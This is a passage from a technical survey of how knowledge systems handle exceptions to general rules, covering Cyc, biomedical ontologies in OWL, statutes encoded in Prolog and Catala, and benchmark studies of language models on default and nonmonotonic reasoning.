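Lenat and Marcus base their case for Cyc on sixteen abilities rather than on its breadth. They argue that an AI system needs these abilities before people can trust it where mistakes have serious consequences, and that Cyc had engineering solutions for them while language models struggled with most. The sixteen include revising earlier answers when new information arrives, weighing arguments for and against, and keeping track of context. Above all, Cyc can explain its answers, because each argument comes with a full record of its steps and the source of every fact and rule in it. Lenat and Marcus add that other symbolic systems gained speed by restricting too severely what their languages can express.

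The record of steps lets a reader find and correct a false premise, but it is less useful for finding a missing exception. A complete record of MYCIN's reasoning about cholera would contain a sensible path from the bacteria to tetracycline, with no false steps. A reader would notice the problem only if they already knew that the patient needed something else. The comparison with language models is also dated, and it relies on individual mistakes by the chatbots of 2023 rather than on a test that put the same questions to both kinds of system.

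Lenat and Marcus propose using language models to draft assertions for Cyc, and using Cyc to check what the models produce. When the Cyc team asked GPT-3 to translate a question about touching a blue object in Paris on a certain date, the result at first looked nearly right, but it represented the date as touching the object.

Researchers have already used Cyc to check statistical findings in medicine. In a project with the Cleveland Clinic for the US National Library of Medicine, statistical analysis of patient databases found many correlations between genetic mutations and diseases, most of them noise. For each correlation, Cyc looked for a chain of causes that could explain it, for example from a mutation to a neighbouring gene, to a protein, to a reaction and finally to early osteoporosis. Such a chain usually predicted something else, such as slightly raised vitamin D levels, which the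 researchers could look up in the patient records. If a chain relied on a default with an unknown exception, its prediction could therefore fail against the data. Cyc's everyday assertions were seldom tested this way.

An earlier prototype looked for errors in databases. It could flag employees whose records showed them starting work before they were born, or charging dinners in several cities on the same night. A default is good enough for this job even if it has unlisted exceptions, because a person reviews the flagged records. If an employee had lent a colleague the company card, for example, the reviewer would leave the record unchanged.

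## Ontologies and statutes: written rules with written exceptions

The Cyc team tried to write down all kinds of everyday knowledge. Hand-written rules have lasted better in narrower fields, including two with many exceptions. Biologists and doctors classify cells, genes and diseases in ontologies, which are knowledge bases that define a field's terms and arrange them in classes. Governments calculate taxes and benefits with programs that apply the rules in statutes. One possible explanation is that someone in each field has the authority to decide what the exceptions are, though this fits statutes better than biology.

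### A web language without defaults

Many biomedical ontologies use OWL, the Web Ontology Language, which the World Wide Web Consortium first published as a standard in 2004. OWL builds on description logics, a family of logics for defining classes. Most of these logics are fragments of first-order logic. OWL is monotonic by design, so if a hospital imports another group's ontology into its own, every conclusion that followed before still follows.

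OWL's designers also wanted classification to be predictable. In classification, a program called a reasoner compares definitions to work out which classes fall under which others. In OWL 2 DL, the main version of the language, a reasoner can always find every such relation in finite time, but in the worst case it may take impractically long. Default rules could make this harder by adding the second source of difficulty in Reiter's logic, the choice of which rules to apply. A smaller version, OWL 2 EL, excludes "or" and most uses of "not" so that classification time grows only polynomially with the size of the ontology. SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with more than 350,000 concepts, keeps largely to EL, and an ordinary computer can classify it in under a minute.

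### A cell without a nucleus

Human cells have a nucleus, but red blood cells lose theirs as they mature. Suppose an ontology of human cells contains three strict rules:

1. Every cell has a nucleus.
2. Every mature red blood cell is a cell.
3. No mature red blood cell has a nucleus.

A description logic expresses the first rule as Cell ⊑ ∃hasPart.Nucleus. The symbol ⊑ means "is a subclass of", and the right-hand side is the class of things with at least one nucleus as a part. Together the rules entail that there are no mature red blood cells, just as the strict rules about birds entailed that there were no penguins, and the reasoner reports that the class cannot have members. If a laboratory enters a single such cell, the whole ontology becomes inconsistent.

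One workaround is to weaken the first rule to "every cell has a nucleus or developed from a cell that had one", which is true of red blood cells. But we can no longer conclude from the rule that a liver cell has a nucleus, so someone has to state this separately for liver cells, nerve cells and every other type that has one.

The author can instead split the class. The Cell Ontology, a widely used classification of cell types, has one class for cells with a nucleus and another for cells without. Someone then has to assign each type of cell to the right class, and if we know only that something is a cell, we can't infer whether it has a nucleus. Further exceptions require more splits. Mature red blood cells, for example, also lack mitochondria, the structures that supply most cells with energy. Ten such traits, each present or absent, allow up to 1,024 combinations.

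The third option is to leave the rule out of the logic and write "cells normally have a nucleus, but mature red blood cells do not" in an annotation, which is a comment attached to the class. People and other software can read it, but the reasoner ignores it.

### The case against restricted languages

Doyle and Patil criticized this approach to language design in *Two Theses of Knowledge Representation* (1991), before OWL existed. They targeted the descendants of KL-ONE, a system from which description logics also developed. Hector Levesque and Ronald Brachman had argued that a general-purpose language should omit anything that could make classification too slow, because people with critical applications need prompt, correct and complete answers.

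Doyle and Patil reply that such a language is not general-purpose, because it can't express many ordinary definitions. Essential hypertension, for example, is high blood pressure with none of the known causes. NIKL, one of the KL-ONE family, couldn't define a class by negation, so an author had to enter the term without a definition and place it in the hierarchy by hand. When researchers rewrote a program for diagnosing acid-base disorders in NIKL, the system could classify fewer than a third of its concepts. The language's limits were only part of the reason, since some of the unclassified concepts were natural kinds, like "cat", which nobody can define exactly.

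Their criticism also applies to annotations. NIKL let users attach data that the classifier ignored, and users did this for whatever the language could not express. Two medical programs had used the same notion of causality and shared some software, but they became incompatible when the people who translated them into NIKL invented different ways to represent causes. Exceptions recorded in annotations carry the same risk unless everyone agrees on a format.

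Doyle and Patil would rather have a fully expressive language, with a classifier that is sometimes incomplete and that users can interrupt. They also want approximate classification using defaults. They point out that NIKL's classifier took exponential time in the worst case but was fast in practice.

OWL's designers later solved part of this problem. OWL 2 DL has both "or" and "not", so it can express the definition of essential hypertension, but reasoning in it can be very slow in the worst case. Ontology writers who keep to EL for speed still can't write that definition, and neither OWL 2 DL nor EL has defaults.

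### Adding defaults to an ontology

Several groups have developed defeasible description logics, which add default rules to the strict ones. Bonatti, Lutz and Wolter used circumscription in 2006, and others have used rational closure. The first rule about cells then becomes "cells typically have a nucleus". We can conclude that liver cells typically have one, and the rule about red blood cells causes no contradiction.

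The weaknesses of the underlying methods carry over. Under rational closure, for example, red blood cells would inherit none of the other typical properties of cells, just as penguins did not inherit wings.

In *Know your exceptions*, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) compare the assumptions behind four of the older methods on which these logics build. Their comparison gives ontology authors some help in choosing among those methods.

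| System | Why a general rule can fail | Does it mark the exceptions? | Is the rule itself a sentence of the logic? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-world assumption | Our knowledge is incomplete | Has no rules with exceptions | Has no rules with exceptions |
| Circumscription | Some individuals are abnormal | Yes | Yes |
| Default logic | Our knowledge is incomplete | No | No |
| Autoepistemic logic | Our knowledge is incomplete | No | Yes |

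The third column matters most to people who maintain an ontology. With circumscription, they could ask for a list of abnormal cells and review it, but with default logic they would have to search for cells that meet a rule's prerequisite but not its justification. Sacco and colleagues leave defeasible description logics for later work and do not test any of the systems on a real ontology.

Defeasible description logics are still mostly a research subject. OWL 2 has no construct for default rules, and large ontologies such as SNOMED CT use strict ones. Researchers have built prototypes, including a plug-in for the ontology editor Protégé. In *A tutorial on default reasoning*, Antoniou (1998) blamed the slow uptake of default reasoning in general on a lack of usable tools, and expected them to arrive soon. Fast answer set solvers have since appeared, which makes this explanation less convincing.

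Another possible reason is that strict rules catch mistakes. Sacco and colleagues distinguish three ways a case can conflict with a general statement. The statement may be false, the record of the case may be wrong, or both may be correct and the case is an exception. If a curator mistakenly records that nerve cells have no nucleus, a strict rule produces a contradiction that someone has to resolve. Under a default rule, nerve cells would count as one more exception, and the mistake might go unnoticed.

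### A statute as a logic program

Drafters of statutes usually put the general rule first and the exceptions later, sometimes many pages away or in another document. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated much of the 1981 citizenship statute into an extended form of Prolog. Fariba Sadri, then a student, did most of the work in two months without legal help. The complete program had about 500 rules.

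Section 11 of the Act covers people who were citizens of the United Kingdom and Colonies, with the right to live in the United Kingdom, just before the Act came into force. They became British citizens "subject to subsection (2)", which contains an exception and an exception to that exception. In simplified form:

```
citizen(X)   :- uk_and_colonies(X), right_of_abode(X), not prevented(X).
prevented(X) :- p(X), not q(X).
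```

Here p and q stand for the conditions in subsection (2). This is the method of collecting exceptions under a single condition, and negation as failure suits it well. The subsection determines who counts as prevented, so if we can't show that someone is prevented, we can normally assume they are not. Sergot and colleagues add that this assumption is safe only if no other law is relevant, which can be hard to establish.

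Abandoned babies were harder. Under section 1, a newborn found abandoned in the United Kingdom counts as the child of a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". A qualifying parent is one who was a British citizen or settled in the country. Leaving aside the place and date of birth, the rule is:

```
citizen(X) :- found_abandoned(X), not -qualifying_parent(X).
```

The rule needs both kinds of negation, and Prolog had only negation as failure. If we replace the minus sign with a second "not", a baby whose parents are unknown has no provable qualifying parent and so does not become a citizen, which is the opposite of what the drafters intended. The team worked around this by having the program ask its user about the parents' status once both parents had been identified. If the parents turn up later and neither qualifies, the conclusion that the baby is a citizen has to be withdrawn.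 The Act has no provision for this, so the drafters do not seem to have thought of it.

Because the law was already in writing, nobody had to extract rules from an expert's memory, as MYCIN's developers had to. But adding a section could mean rewriting earlier rules. Under section 47, for example, a child could become legitimate when the parents married. Whether a man was legally the father could therefore depend on the date, so Sadri had to change every rule that mentioned parents. Sergot and colleagues write that whether a change was easy was largely a matter of luck.

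### A tax rule in Catala

*Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) presents a programming language designed for statutes, with default rules at its core. The law professor Sarah Lawsky had argued that default logic with priorities best matches the way statutes work. Programmers using Catala put the code for each paragraph of a statute directly below its text, so that lawyers can check one against the other.

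Their main example is section 121 of the US tax code, on profits from selling one's home. A seller who has owned the home and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years pays no tax on the first $250,000 of profit. For a married couple filing a joint return, the limit rises to $500,000 if three conditions hold:

- At least one spouse meets the ownership requirement.
- Both meet the residence requirement.
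- Neither has used this exemption for another sale in the past two years.

In slightly shortened form, the code for the limit is:

```
definition gain_cap equals $250,000
exception definition gain_cap
  under condition paragraph_A_applies
  consequence equals $500,000
```

Suppose a couple makes a profit of $400,000. If all three conditions hold, they pay no tax on it. If one spouse used the exemption for another home last year, the exception does not apply. Under a further paragraph, the couple's limit is then the sum of the limits each spouse would have if unmarried, which is $250,000 plus zero, so $150,000 is taxable.

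To find the limit, a Catala program first checks the exceptions. If exactly one applies, the program uses its value. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that rule's condition holds. If two or more apply, it stops with an error. Exceptions can have exceptions, which the program handles in the same way.

In Catala, the word "exception" marks the second definition as overriding the first, so the program does not have to work out which rule is more specific. Without that word, both definitions would apply to a qualifying couple and the program would stop. Reiter's logic would instead allow two extensions, one for each limit, but a tax office needs a single answer to calculate the couple's bill.

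The fixed order also simplifies the computation. Merigoux and colleagues first tried a more general version that compared priorities while the program ran, but it was almost impossible to explain, and they found it unnecessary for statutes. Their compiled program for French family benefits takes about half a millisecond per household.

However, conflicts show up only when a case triggers them. *CUTECat* (2024) presents a tool that looks for such cases in advance. It runs a program on sample inputs and works out which changes to the inputs would make the program take a different path. This can reveal two exceptions that clash or a situation that the drafters forgot, but not an exception that the programmer left out if the program still produces an answer.

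Lawyers are supposed to catch that kind of mistake, but there is little evidence that they can. Merigoux and colleagues showed 18 law students part of the code for section 121, with a deliberate error in it. Seven said they could certify that the code matched the law, and only two of those had spotted the error. The students had no programming experience and had learned about Catala that day, so experienced reviewers might do better.

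### What the French benefits revealed

The rules for French family benefits take up 27 articles of the social security code, plus various executive orders. Merigoux and colleagues translated all of them and found no differences from the government's online simulator in their test cases. But the simulator did not cover children in the care of social services, so they read its source code, which belongs to an open project called OpenFisca. The code left out an exception that exempts families with one child in the overseas territories from an income cap. OpenFisca corrected the error after they reported it.

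This is a clear case of programmers missing an exception that an authority had set down in writing. It is only one error in one benefit, though, and Merigoux and colleagues found it by reading code rather than by running their own.

*Rules, Computation and Politics* reports an attempt to reproduce the official calculation of housing benefits without access to its source code. The researchers also interviewed the civil servants who write the housing law. They found that developers had made many small, unnoticed choices, some of which simplified the law or hid parts of it.

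Even a person's age can require such a choice. Someone born on 29 February has no birthday in most years, so a program needs a rule for whether they turn 18 on 28 February or 1 March. According to *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (2024), three of the articles behind the housing benefit compare the claimant's age with a fixed number, and the Catala programmers had to add and justify an explicit rule for rounding dates.

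### How far authority explains it

Exceptions are easier to handle in law because an authority creates them. A family is exempt from an income cap only if a legislature created the exemption, whereas a bird may be unable to fly even if no one has listed its species as an exception. If the statute's list is complete by law, the closed-world assumption is correct and not merely convenient. Lawyers also have conventions for ranking conflicting rules. Antoniou mentions that federal law overrides state law in the United States, and that a later law overrides an earlier one.

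But someone still has to find all the exceptions. Bae (2026), in *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, wrote a program to decide whether Korean companies legally counted as small or medium-sized, and compared its answers with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies disclosed their own status. When Korea changed its size limits in 2015, companies that had qualified under the old limits kept their status until 31 March 2018. This exception was in an addendum, not in the main text of the law. Adding it to the program raised agreement from 83–86% to 89–90%.

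The addendum also left open whether companies that were now too large could have a further three years of grace after that date, so the scope of the authority's written exception remained unsettled. Bae thought they could not, and the companies' statements supported this reading in 130 of the 189 cases where the two readings gave different answers. The companies may have been wrong about their own status, so these figures measure agreement with practice, not legal correctness.

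A deeper difficulty is that a rule can be vague about what it covers, which lawyers call open texture. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the best-known example in 1958, a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or toy cars, just as it is unclear whether a flapping hen flies. Adding exceptions for ambulances and police cars would not remove this vagueness.

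The park rule can also have exceptions that nobody listed. Lon Fuller, replying to Hart, imagined local patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but the rule's drafters probably did not mean to keep it out. If the list of exceptions were treated as complete, the truck would be barred, whereas a judge may decide that the rule does not apply.

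Programs handle open texture by passing the question to a person. The nationality program could answer that Peter is a citizen "if he is of good character" and leave an official to judge his character. Bae gives an example from Germany, where hospitals generally must perform a minimum number of certain operations each year to be allowed to continue performing them. Whether a hospital below the threshold may continue can depend on whether its insurers have "justified substantial doubts" about its forecast, which a program cannot judge. Over four years of decisions, the share of hospitals below the threshold that kept their entitlement rose from 34% to 64%.

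The successful projects mostly avoided such questions. Sergot and colleagues chose an Act so new that no court had ruled on it, and Merigoux and colleagues restricted Catala to areas of law that leave little to interpretation. Antoniou reports that most early attempts to apply AI to law failed because they missed important points such as open texture. So the evidence that a fixed list is enough comes largely from statutes in which the list settles most cases. Under other statutes, the system also depends on officials and courts to decide the remaining cases.

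Biology has no equivalent authority. Curators can decide what "red blood cell" means in their ontology, but not which cells have a nucleus. In humans, the exceptions to the rule that cells have a nucleus include mature red blood cells, the fibre cells in the lens of the eye and the cells on the surface of the skin, all of which lose theirs. Red blood cells typically have no nucleus in mammals and typically have one in amphibians, but in some slender salamanders most red blood cells have none. A curator who had entered a strict rule that amphibian red blood cells have a nucleus would have to correct it on learning this.

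Ontology developers handle exceptions mainly by writing fewer general rules. They keep what holds for every member of a class, divide classes until more rules hold, and leave much of what is only typical to annotations or the reader's own knowledge. This works well for classifying diseases or finding every record about a type of cell. But if a user knows only that a sample contains a human cell and asks whether the cell has a nucleus, such an ontology returns "unknown", although any biologist would expect one.

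## How language models handle exceptions

A large language model asked whether a human cell has a nucleus will normally answer that the cell probably does, and may add that mature red blood cells do not. Nobody entered either statement as a rule. The model learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the predictions, and the weights come to reflect both the regularities people write about and the exceptions.

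This avoids most of the labour that went into Cyc, since nobody has to list the exceptions to a rule or choose a context for it. But the rules aren't written down. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) describes them as learned dispositions to give certain outputs for certain inputs. Nobody can look up whether a model treats "cells have a nucleus" as a strict rule or a default, or correct the rule by editing one line. Researchers therefore mostly study how models handle exceptions by asking them questions.

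### Knowing exceptions and reasoning with them

A model may have learned that penguins do not fly and still draw the wrong conclusion from stated rules. It may also answer a question about Tweety the penguin correctly from memory, without using the rules. Lehmann used meaningless letters in his examples to avoid this problem with people, and researchers now use invented words with models. If the premises are that zarpies live in the ocean and that Sue is a zarpie, the model cannot have learned the answer from its training text.

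Earlier work was largely about knowledge. In 2020 Sumithra Bhakthavatsalam and colleagues published GenericsKB, a large collection of generic statements. In 2023 Emily Allaway and colleagues paired generics with instances, such as a sparrow that flies, and with exceptions, such as penguins. Such a collection can supply the exceptions to a rule, but a program must still infer what follows about a particular bird. By 2025 Allaway and Kathleen McKeown were testing this kind of inference, with 12 models and five rules of default reasoning.

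### Twenty patterns of inference

Kirkpatrick and Sterken ran a larger test, with 28 models and 20 patterns of inference from the literature on nonmonotonic logic. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and they include versions of GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Each question gave some premises and asked whether "we can defeasibly infer" a conclusion, and the model had to answer yes or no. These are five of the patterns:

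| Premises | Conclusion | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Birds fly. Tweety is a bird. | Tweety flies | Yes |
| Birds fly. Penguins don't. All penguins are birds. Tweety is a penguin. | Tweety doesn't fly | Yes |
| Quakers are pacifists. Republicans are not. Nixon is both. | Nixon is a pacifist | No |
| Adults have driving licences. Mary doesn't have one. | Mary isn't an adult | Yes |
| Dogs are hairy. Dogs have four legs. Fido is a three-legged dog. | Fido is hairy | Yes |

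On the 15 patterns that the researchers considered uncontroversial, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 96.0%, and the June 2023 version of GPT-4 93.5%. Guessing would give 50%. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 48%, and the largest Code Llama model only 6.5%. Answers to questions with invented words correlated closely (0.95) with answers to questions with real words, so the high scores do not depend on remembering facts about animals. However, the models may have learned the patterns, which come from published papers.

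The expected answers are less settled than the word "uncontroversial" suggests. Rational closure allows the inference about Mary, but Reiter's default logic does not, because its rules cannot be used in reverse. Default logic lets us conclude that Fido is hairy, but rational closure does not, because it applies neither rule about dogs to him once he breaks one. Experiments by Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier found that people often hesitate in cases like Fido's. Kirkpatrick and Sterken took their answers from expert judgments in the literature and did not argue that everyone ought to reason that way. A model that disagrees about Mary or Fido may just be following a different logic.

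### Is "defeasibly infer" a fair question?

The researchers also asked the models to reason step by step before answering. Among the 18 models that had scored above 75%, accuracy fell by an average of 11.1 percentage points, though four improved. Three older open models (Yi Chat 34B and two versions of Llama 2) lost between 33 and 42 points each, and without them the average fall was less than 6 points.

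In one of the errors, the premises were that hummingbirds drink nectar, that Frank and Henry are hummingbirds, that Frank doesn't drink nectar, and that Henry is quick. Gemini 1.5 Flash correctly wrote that Henry *likely* drinks nectar. It then wrote that Frank's case makes the inference defeasible, meaning that it could be false, and answered no. It had treated "defeasible" as a reason to reject the inference, when the question was whether a defeasible inference was acceptable.

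"Defeasibly" is a technical term, so a low score may partly reflect trouble with the word. Two further results support this. Several weak models improved a great deal when given four solved examples before the question, including Claude 3 Haiku by 25 points and the smallest Llama 2 model by 29. On one pattern, results for "defeasibly infer" and "defeasibly conclude" had a correlation of 0.99, but the correlation fell to 0.47 when "reasonably" replaced "defeasibly".

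Ordinary wording also has a drawback, because "is it reasonable to conclude" can lead a model to judge whether the premises are true. The question is fair to a model that clearly understands the term, and the best models did well without any examples. But a wrong answer is weak evidence that a model cannot reason with exceptions. It would be better to ask directly whether Henry drinks nectar and allow "unknown" as an answer.

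Kirkpatrick and Sterken also compared generics with universals. For eight patterns, they asked whether the conclusion "deductively follows", once with a generic premise such as "cats are cute" and once with "all cats are cute". In the simplest pattern, where Chuck is a cat, the conclusion that he is cute follows only from the universal. On average, the models answered yes about 75% of the time in both versions. They usually answered no when another premise stated that Chuck was not cute, so they were not just answering yes out of habit.

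The result resembles the way adults accept "all ducks lay eggs", although no people answered these questions for comparison. One of the models' supposed errors also seems sensible. If all birds fly and Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, the premises contradict each other, so in classical logic it follows that Tweety flies. The models gave this "correct" answer only 7% of the time.

### Writing the exception rule

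Batzoglou (2026), in *ABD*, tested whether models can write the exception themselves. Each problem contains a default rule with McCarthy's abnormality predicate, and several small worlds in which some objects break the rule. One such rule is that any object related by R to something with property P has property Q, unless it is abnormal:

∀x (∃y (R(x, y) ∧ P(y)) ∧ ¬Ab(x) → Q(x))

The model has to write one formula that defines Ab and makes the rule true in every world. It may not name particular objects or define the abnormal ones as those that lack Q. Since a formula that made everything abnormal would always satisfy the rule, a solver also counts the exceptions and compares the count with the smallest number each world requires. The solver then checks the formula on five new worlds generated in the same way.

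Batzoglou gave 600 of these problems to 11 models between January and March 2026. The table shows six of the models. Formula size is the average number of symbols in the formulas that worked on the original worlds.

| Model | Works on the original worlds | Extra exceptions per world | Works on new worlds | Formula size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 62.2% | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 69.7% | 12.3 |
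| DeepSeek Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 80.6% | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 82.2% | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 24.8% | 65.9 |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 19.0% | 6.9 |

GPT-5.4 came closest to the smallest number of exceptions, but it did so with long formulas that covered many separate cases and seldom worked on new worlds. Across models, 85% of the working formulas that were no longer than a reference solution also worked on the new worlds, compared with 28% of longer ones. Like the list of penguins, ostriches and caged birds, a long formula can fit every exception seen so far and still fail on the next one.

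The count of extra exceptions is a somewhat harsh measure, because the minimum allows a different choice of exceptions in each world, and possibly no single formula can match it. The results on new worlds do not have this problem.

### An exception of the right size

An exception can be too narrow or too broad. Cooper, Sadhu and Velasquez (2026), in *DeFAb*, illustrate this with a small theory modelled on the Gene Ontology, a vocabulary that biologists use to record what the products of genes do. It has three gene products, e₁, e₂ and e₃. All three have a certain broad annotation, and by default anything with the broad annotation also has a narrower one, X. The first two come from a group of species T, and e₃ comes from a different group, U:

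- parent(e₁), parent(e₂), parent(e₃)
- member(e₁, T), member(e₂, T), member(e₃, U)
- parent(x) ⇒ R(x, X)

Here parent(x) means that x has the broad annotation, R(x, X) means that x has the narrower annotation X, and ⇒ marks a default rule. The theory predicts X for e₁, e₂ and e₃. An observation then shows that e₁ does not have X, and the task is to add an exception. The intended exception is that the default does not apply to group T, which should remove the predictions for e₁ and e₂ but keep the one for e₃.

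| Proposed exception | Prediction for e₁ | Prediction for e₂ | Prediction for e₃ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e₁ | Withdrawn | Kept | Kept | Too narrow |
| Everything with the broad annotation | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Too broad |
| Members of T | Withdrawn | Withdrawn | Kept | Correct |

A program checks an answer by computing all the theory's predictions before and after the change. The answer passes if the change removes R(e₁, X) and R(e₂, X) and no other predictions. The exception only has to block the default, as an undercutting defeater does, so the theory need not imply that e₂ lacks X.

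The observation about e₁ does not by itself show that the exception is T rather than just e₁. A fair problem must include enough other evidence to settle the question. Cooper and colleagues plan to require that a simple search program can solve every problem from the evidence the model sees.

They have not yet tested any models on this task. The problems they have released use a weaker standard, under which only the challenged prediction may disappear. In the example, the exception for e₁ alone would meet that standard, but the exception for T would not, because it also removes the prediction for e₂.

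Six models attempted 336 of the released problems, of which only 36 involved exceptions and the rest a missing fact or rule. GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) and GPT-6.1 Sol (September 2026) solved all 336 under two styles of prompt, but simple symbolic methods also solved them all. The other models were two versions of Claude Sonnet, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. Of their 1,054 failures, 652 were answers that broke the required format, 366 ran out of space, and only 36 were properly formed answers that did not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 133 problems with one style of prompt and all 336 with the other. These scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the models reason with exceptions, and no evidence of whether they can choose the right scope for one.

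### Revising a conclusion

The tests described so far present all the information at once. *DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) instead tests whether models revise a conclusion as new facts arrive, using 900 conversations about invented kinds of things. Each conversation begins with some default rules and a hypothesis, then adds one fact at a time. After each fact, the model answers whether the hypothesis holds (yes, no or unknown). In the conversations about default rules, it also answers whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference. Some facts are irrelevant, and some come from sources with different priorities.

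The nine models included OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, both from 2025, and versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1. Most were much better at accepting support for a conclusion than at giving it up. After GPT-5.1 had answered yes in the default-rule conversations, it was right about 97% of the time when the next fact supported the hypothesis, but only 3.5% of the time when the next fact defeated it. The gap was only about 25 percentage points in conversations about properties inherited from a wider class.

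Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence for what one already believes and resist evidence against it. Another explanation fits some of the errors. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis but changed its answer correctly in only 20.3% of these cases. Evidence can weaken a conclusion without overturning it, so the model may have treated a decisive exception as one consideration among several. That is still an error under the stated rules, but a different one from ignoring the evidence.

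The answers also depended on the order of the questions. When the researchers asked about the effect of each fact first, the largest Gemma 4 model's accuracy in labelling defeating facts fell from 97% to 26%. A change this large makes it hard to attribute a settled belief to the model.

Extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, almost removed the bias in Qwen3-32B. In the default-rule conversations, the model's gap between supporting and defeating facts fell from 67 points to 1. GPT-5-mini also used extended reasoning, unlike GPT-5.1, but still had a gap of 67 points, so extended reasoning is not enough to remove the bias in every model. The Qwen result is still evidence against treating the fall in Kirkpatrick and Sterken's experiment as a general effect of step-by-step reasoning.

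### Training on problems that a program can check

*ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider range of skills, with 1,440 generated problems across 12 types of task in the ASPIC+ argumentation framework. In half of the task types, the model must formalize or analyse a set of arguments, for example by working out which claims stand. In the rest, it must change the set, for example by adding an argument that defeats an accepted claim. A program checks the answers, and a second, independently written program gave almost identical scores.

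The researchers tested 18 models from the Gemma, GPT-OSS, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemini families. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, solved 82.4% of the problems at its highest reasoning setting and 61.5% at its lowest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved at most 62.9%, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 45.0%, and the larger GPT-OSS model 29.0%. Many wrong answers were nearly right. When asked for the status of several claims, one Qwen model earned 88.7% in partial credit but got every claim right in only 35.8% of problems. Even one wrong status can matter in a knowledge base because other conclusions may depend on it.

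The five evaluations described here do not show how well the strongest models of late 2026 handle exceptions. Deveci and colleagues did not test Claude or OpenAI's proprietary models, and Cooper and colleagues tested GPT-6.1 Sol, from September 2026, on problems that simple symbolic methods also solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, solved only 34.5% of the ArgGYM problems, which suggests such scores go out of date quickly.

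The checking program can also provide the rewards for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and becomes more likely to produce the kinds of answers that earned a reward. Deveci and colleagues trained a small Qwen3.5 model with 4 billion weights this way. On 1,440 problems it had not seen, its success rate rose from 20.4% to 53.3%. Most of the gain came from tasks that involve changing a set of arguments, where the rate rose from 24.4% to 80.0%. On the other tasks, it rose only from 16.4% to 26.6%.

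Little of this improvement carried over to other tests of reasoning with exceptions. On BoardgameQA, which contains contradictory information and rules for resolving it, the model improved from 92.8% to 93.9%. It got slightly worse on the nonmonotonic yes-or-no questions in LogicBench, losing 6.7 points on one type of reasoning about exceptions. On Belief-R, which tests whether models revise earlier conclusions, the model almost never revised them when it should have, before or after training. The experiment, a single training run, is good evidence that automatic checking can teach a model to solve a particular family of problems, but much weaker evidence that the model learned a general skill with exceptions.

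### Leaving the conflicts to a solver

Another approach uses a language model only to translate text into a formal language, and a solver to work out what follows. Many such hybrids use solvers for monotonic logic, which cannot represent defaults. The 2023 paper *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning* instead used answer set programming. A model such as GPT-3 turned the sentences of a story into simple facts, and the researchers wrote the rules by hand.

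In *LLMs as ASP Programmers*, Ishay and Lee (2026) have the model write the whole program, without task-specific rules or instructions. If the solver finds a problem, the model uses the solver's feedback to revise the program. LLM-ASPIC+, by Fang and colleagues, divides the work similarly. According to Deveci and colleagues, a language model does the initial reasoning and connects the rules to the case, and an ASPIC+ component then resolves the conflicts.

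The gain is greatest in the step where DERELAB found most models weak. Once a program contains the right rules, an exception always removes the default conclusion, however often the system has drawn it before. People can also read and correct the rules, as Lenat and Marcus wanted when they proposed combining language models with Cyc. Deveci and colleagues give another reason for this division of labour. In their tests, models that correctly turned a description into a formal theory did not always work out which claims the theory supports.

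But the solver's conclusions are only as good as the translation. Suppose a model translates "birds fly" as the first of these lines instead of the second:

```
flies(X) :- bird(X).
flies(X) :- bird(X), not -flies(X).
```

The first line is a strict rule, so it repeats the confusion of generics with universals in another form. If the text also states that penguins are birds that do not fly and that Tweety is a penguin, the program has no consistent answer set. The solver can report this, which gives the model a chance to correct the rule. If the text mentions only a robin, both versions give the same answer, and the mistake goes undetected until someone adds a bird that does not fly, such as a penguin.

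Other errors never cause a contradiction. McCarthy's rule about the school bus runs with either kind of negation, so running it doesn't show which one matches the text's meaning. Batzoglou's results suggest that errors of meaning may be much more common than errors of form. In ABD, about 3% of the formulas were unreadable even after minor repairs, while 22% were well formed but wrong. The solver could detect the wrong formulas because it had worlds to check them against, which an ordinary text doesn't provide.

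A translation can also leave out background knowledge that readers are expected to supply. If a story includes only the statements that birds fly and that Tweety is a penguin, the solver will not derive that Tweety stays on the ground unless the language model adds the rule about penguins. The model can very probably produce that rule when asked, but here it has to identify the rule as relevant and add it unprompted. This is easy for penguins, but for a rule about crossing a river, the model would have to select which of the leaks, missing oars and other obstacles to include, so part of the qualification problem returns in the translation.
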